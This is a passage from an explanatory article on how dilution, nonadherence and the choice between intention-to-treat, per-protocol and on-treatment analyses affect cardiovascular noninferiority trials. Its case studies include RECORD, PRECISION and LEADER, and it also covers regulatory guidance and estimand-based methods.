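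The deaths are an example of dilution. The two committees agreed on the cause in 199 of the 251 deaths that both reviewed. When a patient with cancer died and the file had little information about the last months, the original committee usually blamed the cancer, while Duke's doctors tended to call the cause unknown. The analysis counted unknown causes as cardiovascular. Duke therefore counted 28 more cardiovascular deaths on rosiglitazone and 25 more in the control group, and the ratio moved from 0.84 to 0.90. Here dilution shrank an apparent benefit, but counting cancer deaths as cardiovascular would shrink an apparent harm in the same way.

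### What re-adjudication could not repair

The doctors who treated the patients and filled in the forms were not blinded, although Duke's doctors were. If a treating doctor never recorded a patient's chest pain, neither a program nor a reader could find it. Mahaffey and colleagues say that they could not overcome the other biases that an open-label design can introduce, and that the number of events the hospitals never reported is unknown. They did check whether the results changed after June 2007, when the trial's leaders published an unplanned interim analysis during the controversy. The ratio for events before that date was also 0.95. This is some reassurance that the publicity didn't distort later reporting, but the check cannot detect a bias present from the start.

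The team also tried to trace patients who had been lost, but it recovered only 328 patient-years, about 1% of the total, because research groups had disbanded, ethics boards refused or delayed approval, and some countries' rules blocked access to records. Follow-up for heart attacks and strokes remained incomplete for about 17% of patients. Duke judged that 35% of the event files it did have held too little information for a confident decision. Excluding those events gave a ratio of 1.01 for the combined outcome.

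Duke also did not re-examine the finding that rosiglitazone was noninferior on the trial's main outcome. It reviewed deaths, heart attacks and strokes, but not the other hospital admissions that made up about half of that outcome, and it drew no conclusion about noninferiority.

The cardiologist Steven Nissen, whose pooled analysis had raised the alarm in 2007, objected that Duke could judge only what GSK supplied, and that GSK, facing lawsuits, had an incentive to supply data selectively. Marciniak said that the FDA should have sent the data to Duke itself, according to BioCentury's *FDA defends RECORD data* (2013). These objections do not prove that GSK withheld anything, but re-adjudicating a company's own database cannot rule that out. Another FDA reviewer, Preston Dunnmon, found no convincing evidence that anyone had manipulated the safety results. His conclusions did not cover the effect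 of the open-label design, according to MDedge's *FDA panel starts review of rosiglitazone CV data*.

The advisory committee that met in June 2013 was reassured that RECORD's findings were reliable but remained uncertain about the drug's cardiovascular risk, according to Pink Sheet's *Avandia Committee Gives Split Vote To Drug, But FDA Clear Winner*. The death results, which depend least on judgement, persuaded the committee that the FDA could relax the restrictions, Pink Sheet's *Avandia Review Endorsement Aided By Good Data, Cultural Shift On Safety* (2013) reports. Later that year the FDA replaced the limits on distribution with training for prescribers. Staff reviewers who had taken part in the meeting favoured ending the risk programme altogether, but senior officials kept this lighter version.

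The decision was reasonable on mortality, where the upper bound was 1.08 and the investigators knew for 96% of patients whether they were alive. The evidence on heart attacks was much weaker. Duke's interval runs from 0.80 to 1.59, so it includes both no effect and the 43% increase in the pooled analysis. Mahaffey and colleagues say that only a large double-blind trial could settle the question. The FDA had halted TIDE, a trial of that kind that included GSK's drug.

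## Why results are demanded both as assigned and as treated

Once investigators have settled which heart attacks happened, they must decide which ones to count. Suppose a patient takes the study drug for a year, stops, and has a heart attack six months later. The investigators can count it against the drug because they assigned him to the drug group, or leave it out because he was no longer taking the drug. With enough such patients, this choice can determine whether the drug passes, and regulators have often wanted to see the results calculated both ways.

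### Three ways to count the same patients

Three analyses are in common use:

- An **intention-to-treat analysis** counts every randomised patient in the assigned group, and every event until follow-up ends, whatever the patient actually took.
- A **per-protocol analysis** keeps only the patients who followed the protocol. They met the entry criteria, took enough of the assigned treatment and avoided forbidden medicines. Everyone else drops out of the analysis, along with their events.
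- An **on-treatment analysis** starts with the patients who took at least some of their treatment. It counts events and follow-up time only while they are taking it and for a set number of days after they stop.

A small invented trial shows how the results differ. It has 1,000 patients on a drug and 1,000 on placebo, and the investigators follow all of them for two years. Patients on placebo have 2 events per 100 patient-years. The drug raises this to 3, but only while patients are taking it. In each group, 400 patients stop after one year for reasons unrelated to their hearts. Leaving chance aside, and ignoring the little follow-up time that patients lose after an event, the trial produces these numbers:

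| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who did not stop early | 600 | 600 |
| Patients who stopped after one year | 400 | 400 |
| Patient-years on treatment | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Events on treatment | 48 | 32 |
| Patient-years after stopping | 400 | 400 |
| Events after stopping | 8 | 8 |

The trial counts only first events, so all the events on treatment occurred in patients who did not stop early. Anyone who stopped after a year had no event during that year.

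The intention-to-treat analysis compares 56 events with 40, a ratio of 1.40. The per-protocol analysis compares 48 events among 600 patients (8.0%) with 32 among 600 (5.3%), a ratio of 1.50. The on-treatment analysis compares 3 events per 100 patient-years with 2, also a ratio of 1.50. The drug raises the risk by half in people who take it, so the per-protocol and on-treatment analyses are right here, and the intention-to-treat analysis understates the excess risk by a fifth.

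### What the other two analyses give up

Per-protocol and on-treatment analyses exclude patients, or part of their follow-up, because of events after randomisation that the drug itself may have influenced. The patients who remain in the two groups may therefore differ in more than their treatment. The invented trial gave the right answer because the same number of patients stopped treatment in each group, for reasons unrelated to risk.

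Suppose that only 200 placebo patients stop, instead of 400. The intention-to-treat ratio is still 1.40 and the on-treatment ratio is still 1.50, but the per-protocol ratio rises to 1.78. The per-protocol analysis excludes the patients who stopped, who had already gone a year without an event, and it now excludes twice as many from the drug group as from the placebo group. This makes the drug look worse than it is, even though the patients who stopped were no healthier or sicker than the rest.

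The error is more dangerous when patients stop treatment because of symptoms that precede an event. Suppose again that 400 patients in each group stop treatment, but that 16 of the 48 patients who had a heart attack on the drug first had chest pain, blamed the drug, and stopped taking it two months before the heart attack. The drug group still has 56 events, so the intention-to-treat ratio stays at 1.40. But only 32 events now fall within the treatment period, the same number as on placebo, so the on-treatment ratio falls to about 1.0. The per-protocol ratio is 1.03. Early stopping by 16 patients out of 1,000 is enough to hide the harm in both of these analyses.

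Counting events for some time after the last dose helps catch harm that appears once patients stop the drug. In CARES, the gout trial, an analysis that ended on the day of the last dose would have missed the jump in events over the following month. A longer window, such as the 365 days in TRAVERSE, catches more of these events but also includes more time off the drug, which somewhat dilutes any difference between the groups.

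### Why passing twice is safer

Different defects distort the intention-to-treat and on-treatment analyses. Patients who stop treatment for reasons unrelated to their health dilute the intention-to-treat result but leave the on-treatment result roughly correct. When patients stop because they are becoming ill, the on-treatment result is distorted, but the intention-to-treat analysis still counts their events as long as the investigators keep following them. If a drug has to pass both analyses, a defect can produce a false pass only if it distorts both.

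A drug can't pass both tests more often than it passes the harder one. Suppose a drug with a true ratio of 1.3 enters the 611-event trial, and dilution hides half its excess risk. The drug passes the intention-to-treat analysis 33% of the time. If the on-treatment analysis is unbiased, the drug passes it 2.5% of the time, and so passes both at most 2.5% of the time. No correction for running two tests is necessary, because the company has to succeed on both and doesn't get the two chances to be lucky that it would have if success on either were enough.

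This protection depends on at least one of the analyses being close to the truth. Some defects push both ratios toward 1, and the false-pass rate can then exceed 2.5% however many analyses the company has to pass.

### The price in events

The on-treatment analysis has fewer events, so its confidence interval is wider. If 70% of the 611 events happen on treatment, the analysis has 428 events. The standard error rises from 0.081 to 0.097, and the highest observed ratio that passes falls from 1.11 to 1.08. A harmless drug then passes the on-treatment test only 77% of the time, compared with 90% for the intention-to-treat test. It passes both about 76% of the time, because the two tests share most of their events and a drug that passes the on-treatment test nearly always passes the other.

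The trial would need 611 events on treatment, and therefore about 873 in total, to restore the 90% chance. At 3 events per 100 patient-years, it would need roughly 29,000 patient-years of follow-up instead of 20,000. The follow-up needed grows as more patients stop the drug, which gives companies a reason to keep patients on it.

### PRECISION and its four criteria

PRECISION, a trial of the painkiller celecoxib, had to show noninferiority both as assigned and as treated, and most of its patients stopped treatment. Celecoxib belongs to the same class as rofecoxib, which left the market in 2004 after a placebo-controlled trial found cardiovascular harm. The FDA let celecoxib stay on the market but required a cardiovascular safety trial, which Pfizer, the drug's maker, paid for.

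The investigators randomly assigned patients with arthritis and a raised cardiovascular risk to celecoxib or to an older painkiller, either naproxen or ibuprofen. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug. There was no placebo group, because every patient needed daily treatment for pain. The main outcome was cardiovascular death, a nonfatal heart attack or a nonfatal stroke. After excluding 141 people who had enrolled fraudulently or more than once, the investigators analysed 24,081 patients.

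Under the original plan, a drug counted as noninferior only if its estimated hazard ratio was no higher than 1.12 and the upper confidence bound was below 1.33, in both the intention-to-treat and the on-treatment analysis. The on-treatment analysis counted events up to 30 days after the last dose. The limit on the estimate added little at first, because the plan called for 762 events across three groups, or about 508 for each pair of drugs. With that many events, a ratio much above 1.12 would have an upper bound above 1.33 anyway.

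The planners assumed that 2% of patients would have an event each year and that 40% would stop taking their drug. But enrolment was slow, events were rarer than expected and 68.8% of patients stopped taking their drug. On average, patients took their drug for 20 months and remained in follow-up for 34 months.

### Why the on-treatment limit rose from 1.33 to 1.40

Because so many patients were not taking their drugs, on-treatment events accumulated too slowly. The investigators amended the protocol on the recommendation of the trial's monitoring committee and after consulting the FDA. They lowered the intended power from 90% to 80% and the planned number of events to 580 in the intention-to-treat analysis and 420 on treatment. They also raised the on-treatment limit for the upper bound to 1.40 but kept the intention-to-treat limit at 1.33.

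These numbers follow from the method used for the 611-event trial. The 580 events amount to about 387 for each pair of drugs, which gives 80% power to exclude 1.33 if the two drugs are equally safe. The 420 on-treatment events amount to 280 for each pair, which gives only 66% power at a limit of 1.33 but 80% at 1.40. Keeping 80% power at 1.33 would have taken 580 on-treatment events, and probably about 800 events in all.

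This was practical, but it weakened the analysis that protects against dilution, and did so because dilution had turned out to be severe. The monitoring committee that recommended the change had also seen results by treatment group. When a margin changes during a trial, it is hard to dispel the suspicion that someone chose it to fit the data, even when, as here, there is an innocent explanation.

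| Comparison | Intention-to-treat ratio (95% interval) | On-treatment ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Celecoxib against naproxen | 0.93 (0.76–1.13) | 0.90 (0.71–1.15) |
| Celecoxib against ibuprofen | 0.85 (0.70–1.04) | 0.81 (0.65–1.02) |
| Ibuprofen against naproxen | 1.08 (0.90–1.31) | 1.12 (0.89–1.40) |
| Highest upper bound allowed | 1.33 | 1.40 |

The change made no difference to celecoxib, whose upper bounds were all well below 1.33, but it decided the comparison of ibuprofen with naproxen. The on-treatment estimate was 1.12 and its upper bound was 1.40, both equal to the limits, and the investigators reported that ibuprofen "just met" the criteria. Under the original limit of 1.33, ibuprofen would have failed the on-treatment analysis despite passing as assigned, with an intention-to-treat upper bound of 1.31.

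### What the agreement in PRECISION is worth

The two analyses gave nearly the same result for celecoxib, which the investigators took as a sign that low adherence was unlikely to have influenced their main conclusions. That inference is reasonable, but the agreement alone is weaker evidence than it appears.

If celecoxib really raised the risk by 30% compared with naproxen, the on-treatment ratio should have been 1.30 and the intention-to-treat ratio about 1.18, because patients spent about 40% of their follow-up off their drugs. That is a gap of 10%. But the on-treatment analysis had only 278 events for this pair of drugs, compared with 389 in the intention-to-treat analysis, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 6%. The two ratios could therefore easily have agreed even if celecoxib were harmful. The on-treatment upper bound of 1.15 is more persuasive than agreement between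 the ratios, because it makes a true ratio of 1.30 very unlikely if the patients who stopped were typical of the rest.

Celecoxib's class was developed to cause less stomach damage, so the PRECISION investigators expected a difference in gastrointestinal events. Compared with naproxen, celecoxib cut serious gastrointestinal events by 29% in the intention-to-treat analysis (ratio 0.71) and by 55% in the on-treatment analysis (ratio 0.45). Part of that gap could come from differences between the patients who stopped, but its size suggests that dilution was substantial and that the on-treatment analysis could undo much of it. For heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, however, the on-treatment analysis revealed no extra harm from celecoxib.

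Deaths show how the on-treatment analysis can mislead. The three groups had 437 deaths in the intention-to-treat analysis but 205 on treatment, probably because many dying patients stop taking a painkiller weeks or months before they die. For celecoxib against naproxen, the ratio for death from any cause was 0.80 as assigned (0.63 to 1.00) and 0.65 on treatment (0.46 to 0.92). The on-treatment analysis leaves out more than half the deaths, and not at random, so its ratio is weaker evidence that celecoxib saves lives than it appears. The investigators treated the on-treatment results for these other outcomes as exploratory, because differences between the groups in stopping treatment could have influenced them.

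The on-treatment analysis also mostly reflects short-term use. Of the 8,030 celecoxib patients it included, 4,980 were still being counted after a year. A harm that took several years to develop would hardly appear in it, and dilution would hide most of that harm in the intention-to-treat analysis.

Agreement between the as-assigned and as-treated analyses gives no information about events that neither includes. In PRECISION, 27.4% of patients left follow-up early, and the investigators acknowledged that they could not rule out informative censoring. The choice of analysis also can't change the dose patients took. Regulatory limits held most patients on celecoxib to 200 mg a day, whereas an earlier trial had found a higher cardiovascular risk than on placebo at 800 mg a day. PRECISION is good evidence that moderate doses of celecoxib are about as safe for the heart as naproxen or ibuprofen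 at the doses tested, but without a placebo group it can't show that any of the three is safe.

### Regulators' positions from 1998 to 2016

The demand for two analyses grew out of ICH E9, an international guideline on statistical principles for trials that regulators and companies wrote in 1998. It warned that the full analysis set, which is close to the intention-to-treat population with a few justified exclusions, is generally not conservative in a noninferiority trial. It said that planning a per-protocol analysis as well is usually appropriate. Agreement between the two increases confidence in the result, though less so if the per-protocol analysis excludes a large share of the patients.

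European regulators went further. After several applications raised questions about how to interpret superiority and noninferiority trials, their committee on medicines issued *Points to consider on switching between superiority and non-inferiority* (2001), which gave the full analysis set and the per-protocol set "equal importance" in noninferiority trials. The drug-industry association EFPIA later described this guidance as requiring both analyses to reach similar conclusions, which means a trial cannot succeed on one alone.

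CONSORT, a group of researchers and journal editors who set standards for reporting trials, cautioned in its 2012 guidance on noninferiority and equivalence trials that an intention-to-treat analysis often raises the risk of a false claim of noninferiority. It also cautioned that excluding patients who did not adhere can bias the result in either direction. The group did not rank one analysis above the other, but it considered a conclusion more secure when both supported it.

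In its 2016 guidance on effectiveness trials, the FDA warned that intention-to-treat analyses, although conservative in superiority trials, are not necessarily conservative in noninferiority trials and can lead to an incorrect finding of noninferiority. The agency also said that if defects in a trial may have shrunk the difference between the drugs, reviewers may have to use a smaller margin than the one the company fixed in advance. The size of that reduction may not be known until the trial is over.

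### The case against per-protocol sets

By then, many statisticians agreed that dilution was a problem but doubted that discarding patients, as the per-protocol analysis does, was a good solution. An addendum to ICH E9, which introduced the estimand (a precise statement of the treatment effect that a trial should estimate), raised the question of whether analysts could study protocol violations with less bias than in a "naïve" per-protocol analysis. In a 2024 article on noninferiority trials, Lyngaard and colleagues concluded that these analyses "appear to have no continued role".

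Companies were left unsure whether to plan a per-protocol analysis. Mendolia and Brandau (2025), in *The future of per protocol set analyses in non-inferiority trials*, described a late-stage trial whose team had planned none and didn't know whether regulators would want one. They also pointed out that some protocol deviations, such as a late clinic visit, may not affect how well a drug works. Excluding every patient with a deviation then throws away good data, while deciding which deviations matter leaves room for judgement.

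The European Medicines Agency began replacing its old paper by publishing the *Concept Paper for the Development of a Guideline on Non-Inferiority and Equivalence* (2024). In its comments, EFPIA asked whether companies would still need two analyses and, if so, why one analysis sensitive to differences would not be enough.

A second analysis is useful because one that looks sensitive may miss the patients who stopped because they were becoming ill, and nobody can check this from the result alone. If the first analysis were known to be unbiased, a second would add work but no protection. Adding a per-protocol test to an intention-to-treat test cannot raise the false-pass rate, however biased the per-protocol test is, because the drug still has to pass the intention-to-treat test. Per-protocol analysis does harm when it replaces the intention-to-treat analysis, when it makes a safe drug fail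 because more patients stopped in one group than in the other, or when reviewers treat agreement between two biased results as proof.

### The European draft of November 2025

In its November 2025 consultation draft, the European Medicines Agency abandoned the idea of two equally important analysis sets. The agency proposed that the analysis should typically include all randomised patients, though a company may leave out those who never received treatment in a double-blind trial or who entered the trial by mistake without meeting its criteria. The default use of per-protocol sets "should generally be avoided" in both primary and secondary analyses.

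Companies have to decide in advance how they will handle each kind of event, such as patients switching to the other group's treatment, depending on the question the trial is meant to answer. The agency is not returning to a plain intention-to-treat analysis, which would count these patients as if the switch had made no difference.

The draft still allows an on-treatment analysis like PRECISION's, but the company has to justify it. When analysts set aside data from after patients stopped treatment, to estimate what would have happened if they had continued, the agency asks for the same caution as with missing data, which means making plausible and suitably pessimistic assumptions about the patients who stopped.

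The agency also still expects more than one analysis of the data. It expects companies to plan sensitivity analyses for the case where the new treatment is better than the comparator and the case where it is worse, and to focus on the case with the greater risk of wrongly concluding that the treatment is noninferior. This serves the same purpose as the old rule, but companies can no longer meet the requirement by running a standard second analysis on the patients who followed the protocol.

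The consultation on EMA's *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* closed on 31 May 2026, but no adopted version had appeared by early December 2026. EMA's *Draft consolidated 3-year rolling work plan for the Methodology Working Party* (2025) lists the guideline as ongoing work without a completion date. Meanwhile, the agency already labels its old paper, *Switching between superiority and non-inferiority* (2000), as superseded.

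Companies still report two results. In November 2026, Boehringer Ingelheim (2026) announced that its obesity drug survodutide had met the main goal of a placebo-controlled cardiovascular safety trial under two estimands. For the treatment-regimen estimand, a type that usually counts patients as assigned whether or not they stay on the drug, the hazard ratio was 0.89, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.18. The outcome combined cardiovascular deaths, nonfatal heart attacks and strokes, procedures to reopen heart arteries, and heart failure.

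## When both analyses mislead in the same direction

Reporting two results, as Boehringer Ingelheim did, gives little protection if the same decisions by patients and doctors push both toward a pass.

### A simulated antibiotic trial

Mo and colleagues simulated a trial in which both analyses mislead in the same direction. In it, 800 patients who caught pneumonia while on a ventilator are randomly assigned to a short or long course of antibiotics. The outcome is death within 30 days, and the noninferiority margin is an increase of 10 percentage points. Doctors know the assignment and can depart from it, and only 75% of patients get the assigned course.

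Doctors usually give long courses to severely ill patients and short ones to mildly ill patients. One of the two doctors in the simulated trial also used the short course more than the other did. As a result, the patients who actually took the short course were less ill than those who took the long one.

The intention-to-treat and per-protocol analyses both found the short course noninferior to the long one. An analysis that used inverse probability weighting to correct for illness and doctor found a death rate 11.4 percentage points higher on the short course, with an interval from 3.2 to 19.5. By that analysis, the short course is worse and fails the noninferiority test. But the interval includes differences smaller than the margin, and the researchers say only that the two standard analyses were "possibly" wrong.

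A simpler invented trial shows how this selection works. Each group has 400 patients, half mildly ill and half severely ill. On the long course, 25% of the mildly ill patients and 55% of the severely ill patients die. The short course raises both death rates by 10 percentage points, which is exactly the noninferiority margin. In the short-course group, doctors give half of the severely ill patients the long course instead. In the long-course group, they give half of the mildly ill patients the short course.

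| Analysis | Deaths, short course | Deaths, long course | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| If everyone took the assigned course | 200 of 400 (50%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 10 points |
| Intention-to-treat | 190 of 400 (47.5%) | 170 of 400 (42.5%) | 5 points |
| Per-protocol | 135 of 300 (45%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | None |

Crossover halves the difference in the intention-to-treat analysis. The per-protocol analysis removes 100 severely ill patients from the short-course group and 100 mildly ill patients from the long-course group. Mild cases then make up two-thirds of the short-course group and one-third of the long-course group, so the short-course group's milder illness cancels out its extra deaths.

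A treatment exactly at the margin should pass 2.5% of the time. Here it passes the intention-to-treat analysis about 30% of the time and the per-protocol analysis about 69%. The two analyses share three-quarters of their patients, so nearly every trial that passes the intention-to-treat analysis also passes the per-protocol one. The short course passes both about 29% of the time, so requiring the per-protocol pass as well adds almost no protection.

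Other patterns of nonadherence have the same effect. In six of the 18 patterns that Mo and colleagues summarise, the false-pass rate rose under per-protocol analysis, and in five of those it also rose under intention-to-treat analysis. The per-protocol analysis was unbiased in all six patterns where departures were unrelated to the patient's risk. It protects well against random departures but can give no protection when patients' risk influences what they take.

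Mo and colleagues suspect the same problem in a real trial of patients with rheumatoid arthritis. One group was assigned to reduce their medicine if their disease allowed it, and the other to continue at full dose. In the reduction group, 45 of 121 patients (37%) stayed on the full dose because their disease was poorly controlled. In the full-dose group, 9 of 59 (15%) reduced it because their disease was mild or they had side effects. The per-protocol analysis found 2 percentage points more major flares with reduction. The confidence interval ran from −12 to 12, below the margin of 20, so reduction appeared noninferior, and the intention-to-treat analysis led to the same conclusion. But the per-protocol analysis may have compared milder cases on the reduced dose with more severe cases on the full dose, while crossover diluted the difference in the intention-to-treat analysis.

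That trial's intention-to-treat analysis is defensible if the policy under test is to reduce the dose only when the disease allows it. Keeping some patients on the full dose is then part of the policy, and the analysis measures the policy's effect, though not what a lower dose does to a patient who takes it.

### The on-treatment window

An on-treatment analysis can make the same drug look harmless or clearly harmful, depending on how long the investigators keep counting events after the last dose. In the earlier invented trial, the drug causes 16 extra heart attacks, in patients who stop taking it because of chest pain about two months before their heart attacks. Counting events for 14 days after the last dose gives about 32 on the drug and 32 on placebo, a ratio of 1.0. Counting for 90 days gives about 50 and 34, a ratio of 1.47.

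The gout trial CARES is a milder, real example. The event rate on febuxostat was 0.93 times the rate on allopurinol during treatment but 1.32 times the rate on allopurinol in the 30 days after stopping, so counting events only up to the day of the last dose would have favoured febuxostat.

The painkiller rofecoxib caused a public dispute over how long to count events after patients stop taking a drug. APPROVe, the placebo-controlled trial that led to its withdrawal in 2004, was designed to test whether it prevented colon polyps. The published cardiovascular analysis counted events during treatment and for 14 days after the last dose. Critics argued that later events should count too, because the harm might outlast the drug. A short window also leaves out patients who took the drug for a few months, stopped and then had a heart attack, which can make early use look safer than it is. The analysis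 found harm even with the 14-day limit, so the dispute was mainly about how soon the harm began and how long it lasted. In a noninferiority trial of a drug with a smaller harmful effect, the length of the window could decide whether the drug passes.

Investigators therefore need to fix the window for counting events before they see any results, based on how the drug might cause harm. If it might damage arteries slowly, a 14-day window is too short. If it makes blood clot only while it is in the body, a year-long window adds many events that the drug didn't cause. When nobody knows the mechanism, reporting several windows is informative, provided that the drug has to meet the noninferiority margin in all of them.

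### How often the two analyses disagree

Published trials give less support than theory might suggest to the usual worry that intention-to-treat analysis favors a finding of noninferiority. Aberegg, Hersh and Samore (2017), in *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations*, examined 163 noninferiority trials from five leading medical journals. The trial reports gave more than one analysis for 117 comparisons, and the conclusions differed in only five. In four of these, the treatment met the criterion for noninferiority in the per-protocol analysis but not in the main analysis. In the fifth, it met the criterion in the intention-to-treat analysis but not in the per-protocol analysis, and the investigators still claimed noninferiority. An earlier study of 20 trials also found that intention-to-treat was the stricter analysis.

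Five disagreements are too few to establish a rule. If each analysis were equally likely to be the stricter one, intention-to-treat would be stricter in at least four of five about 19% of the time. But a per-protocol analysis has fewer patients, so its confidence interval is wider and noninferiority is harder to show. A treatment that fails by intention-to-treat can usually pass per protocol only if the estimate moves in its favour, which suggests that the exclusions removed patients who were doing badly on it.

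The hypothetical antibiotic trial would show the same pattern. If it were repeated many times, the short course would fail the noninferiority test in the intention-to-treat analysis but pass it in the per-protocol analysis about 40% of the time, and the reverse would almost never happen. The intention-to-treat analysis can therefore be the stricter of the two even when the difference it measures is badly diluted.

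The two analyses agreed in 112 of 117 comparisons, but they can agree and both be wrong. Aberegg and colleagues also excluded placebo-controlled safety trials of approved drugs, such as the diabetes trials. Patients in those trials are treated for years, so many more of them stop treatment than in a trial of a two-week course of antibiotics. The researchers conclude that a per-protocol analysis should not be trusted over an intention-to-treat one. Their findings are good evidence for that, but weaker evidence that dilution is harmless.

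### Choosing the question first

Under E9(R1), the 2019 addendum to ICH E9 that introduced estimands, investigators should define the effect they want to estimate before choosing an analysis. An estimand specifies the patients, the treatments being compared, the outcome and the summary measure, such as a hazard ratio. It also lists the intercurrent events, which are events after treatment starts that change what the outcome means, such as stopping the drug or adding another one. Investigators choose a strategy for handling each of them.

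The table applies the strategies to the question of whether a diabetes drug causes heart attacks, when the intercurrent event is stopping the drug. The ratios come from the invented trial described earlier. In that trial, the drug raises the rate from 2 to 3 events per 100 patient-years while patients take it, and 400 of the 1,000 patients in each group stop after one year for unrelated reasons.

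| Strategy | What it measures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | The risk after being assigned the drug, whether or not patients stop | 1.40 |
| Hypothetical | The risk if nobody had stopped | 1.50 |
| While on treatment | The risk up to the point of stopping | 1.50 |
| Composite | The risk of either a heart attack or stopping the drug | 1.04 |
| Principal stratum | The risk among people who would keep taking either treatment | Not directly observable |

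The composite result is low because it counts the 400 patients in each group who stop treatment, and they far outnumber the 48 heart attacks on the drug and 32 on placebo. This strategy is better suited to trials of effectiveness, where stopping often means the drug failed, than to trials looking for a rare harm. The principal stratum is hard to use because each patient receives only one of the treatments, so nobody can tell who would also have continued with the other. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) compares the strategies with a hypothetical ideal trial and concludes that "while on treatment" is generally not a well-defined estimand.

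Investigators can use one strategy for patients who stop the drug and another for patients who add a different one. A safety trial might keep counting heart attacks after patients stop the drug (treatment policy) but estimate what would have happened if no patient had added an outside drug (hypothetical). Mütze, Lynggaard and colleagues (2026), in *Estimands and the Choice of Non-Inferiority Margin under ICH E9(R1)*, propose this combination for an imaginary trial comparing a new obesity drug with semaglutide.

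*The Estimand Framework and Causal Inference* (2024) uses PIONEER 1, a trial of semaglutide for diabetes, to separate the effect on blood sugar of being assigned the drug from the effect of taking it continuously for a year. Neither effect is the right one to estimate in general. A health service deciding whether to pay for a drug may care about the effect of being assigned it, while a patient who takes it every day may care about the effect of continuous use.

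The estimand framework does not remove dilution. E9(R1) acknowledges that in noninferiority trials, a treatment-policy estimand raises issues similar to those of the old intention-to-treat analysis. It also says that investigators can choose an estimand that prioritizes detecting differences between treatments, if that suits the regulatory decision.

The choice between a treatment-policy and a hypothetical effect also affects the margin. Mütze and colleagues simulated 150,000 patients on an obesity drug and 150,000 on placebo, and assumed that patients followed the placebo group's average course after an intercurrent event. As more patients had such events, the treatment-policy effect shrank while the hypothetical effect stayed the same. A margin derived from one kind of effect can therefore be wrong for the other, or for a new trial in which more patients stop treatment.

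The same is true of a safety margin. If patients spend 30% of the time off the drug and their risk returns to normal when they stop, a treatment-policy margin of 1.3 corresponds to a ratio of about 1.43 for continuous use.

### Inverse probability weighting

A hypothetical estimand asks about something that did not happen, so the investigators must estimate it. Weighting keeps the patients who followed their assigned treatment, as a per-protocol analysis does, but lets some of them stand in for similar patients who did not. It has four steps:

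1. Record everything that might affect both adherence and the outcome, such as severity of illness, with equal care for patients who adhere and those who don't.
2. Use these records to estimate each patient's chance of following the assigned treatment.
3. Leave out the patients who didn't follow it, and give each remaining patient a weight of one divided by that chance.
4. Compare the weighted groups.

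In the invented antibiotic trial, a severely ill patient in the short-course group had a 50% chance of getting the short course, so each one who got it counts twice. Their 65 deaths become 130, and adding the 70 deaths among mild patients gives 200 deaths in 400 patients. In the long-course group, the mild patients count twice, which gives 160 deaths in 400. The difference is the true one, 10 percentage points.

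In a trial lasting years, the investigators repeat the calculation at each visit. A patient with a 90% chance of continuing at each of three visits has a 73% chance of continuing through all three, so that patient counts as about 1.4 patients. Weights can also use information that arises after randomisation, such as new chest pain, which matters when patients stop because they are becoming ill.

Weighting fails if the investigators don't know why patients departed. If nobody had recorded the severity of the pneumonia, every patient in a group would have had the same weight, and the difference would have been zero, as in the per-protocol analysis. No statistical test can confirm that the records include every important cause.

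Weighting also fails if some kinds of patient never adhere. If every patient with chest pain stops the drug, nobody is left to represent them. If only a few continue, each gets a very large weight. For example, if only 5 of 200 severely ill patients adhered to the short course, each would count 40 times, and one more death among them would move the short-course group's death rate by 10 percentage points.

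### Randomisation as an instrument

Instrumental variable estimation does not require knowing why patients departed from their assigned treatment. It divides the intention-to-treat difference in outcomes by the difference between the groups in the share of patients who took a given treatment. In the invented antibiotic trial, 75% of the short-course group and 25% of the long-course group took the short course, a gap of 50 points. The intention-to-treat difference was 5 points, and dividing 5 by 0.5 gives the true difference of 10 points.

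Randomisation ensures that the assignment and the outcome have no common causes. But as Mo and colleagues point out, the assumption that assignment affects the outcome only through the treatment taken may fail without blinding. If doctors watched patients on the short course more closely because they were worried about it, the extra attention could save lives, which would be counted in the calculation as a benefit of the short course.

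Mo and colleagues say the method is appropriate only when patients cross over to the other trial treatment, not when they take something outside the trial. The calculation would be invalid if placebo patients added a different diabetes drug, as in EXSCEL.

Dividing by 0.5 also doubles the standard error, so the trial would need four times as many patients (3,200 instead of 800) to regain its precision. With only 800, a short course exactly as good as the long one would be found noninferior only about 30% of the time. In the simulated trial of Mo and colleagues, the instrumental variable interval was wide and crossed the margin, so this analysis, like the weighted one, did not show noninferiority. The matching result adds little, because an interval that wide would often cross the margin even if the short course were harmless.

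Repeated measurements can recover some of the precision if analysts accept more assumptions. *Instrumental Variable methods to target Hypothetical Estimands with longitudinal repeated measures data* (2024) applies the approach to STEP 1, a 68-week trial of semaglutide for weight loss, to estimate the effect if everyone had kept taking the drug. The problem was simpler because placebo patients could not get the drug. The analysis assumed that the effect of each dose changes smoothly over time, and found that weight loss faded slowly after patients stopped. A safety trial that counts heart attacks has no comparable series of readings.

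### Re-analyses of the LEADER trial

LEADER tested the diabetes drug liraglutide against placebo in 9,340 patients at high cardiovascular risk. *Heterogeneity amongst GLP-1 RA cardiovascular outcome trials results* describes it as one of the trials run under the FDA's diabetes guidance, with a margin of 1.3. Patients could stop and restart the drug without leaving the trial. *Evaluation of Consistency of Treatment Response Across Regions* calls this common practice in such trials because it keeps as many people as possible under observation.

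Over a median of 3.8 years, 13.0% of patients on liraglutide and 14.9% on placebo had a heart attack, had a stroke or died of cardiovascular causes. The hazard ratio was 0.87, with an interval from 0.78 to 0.97, according to *Mediation analysis of time‐to‐event endpoints accounting for repeatedly measured mediators*.

A 2026 re-analysis in the journal *Clinical Trials* estimated the effect of sustained treatment instead, and its result agreed with the original trial's. This is reassuring about liraglutide, but it is an easy test of the method. If patients had spent 20% of the time off the drug, for example, a ratio of 0.87 would correspond to about 0.84 for continuous use, and both figures are far below 1.3. A drug whose true ratio is near the margin would be a harder test, because the choice of method could reverse the conclusion.

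*Estimation of treatment effects in presence of differential use* (2026) uses LEADER to illustrate a method for handling added medicines when one group uses more of them. The method combines a model of the treatment decisions made during follow-up with a model of each patient's risk, and uses machine learning to help fit both. The estimate is "double robust", meaning that it remains valid if either model is right. This doesn't protect against missing information, such as a symptom that nobody recorded.

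### Whether per-protocol analysis still has a role

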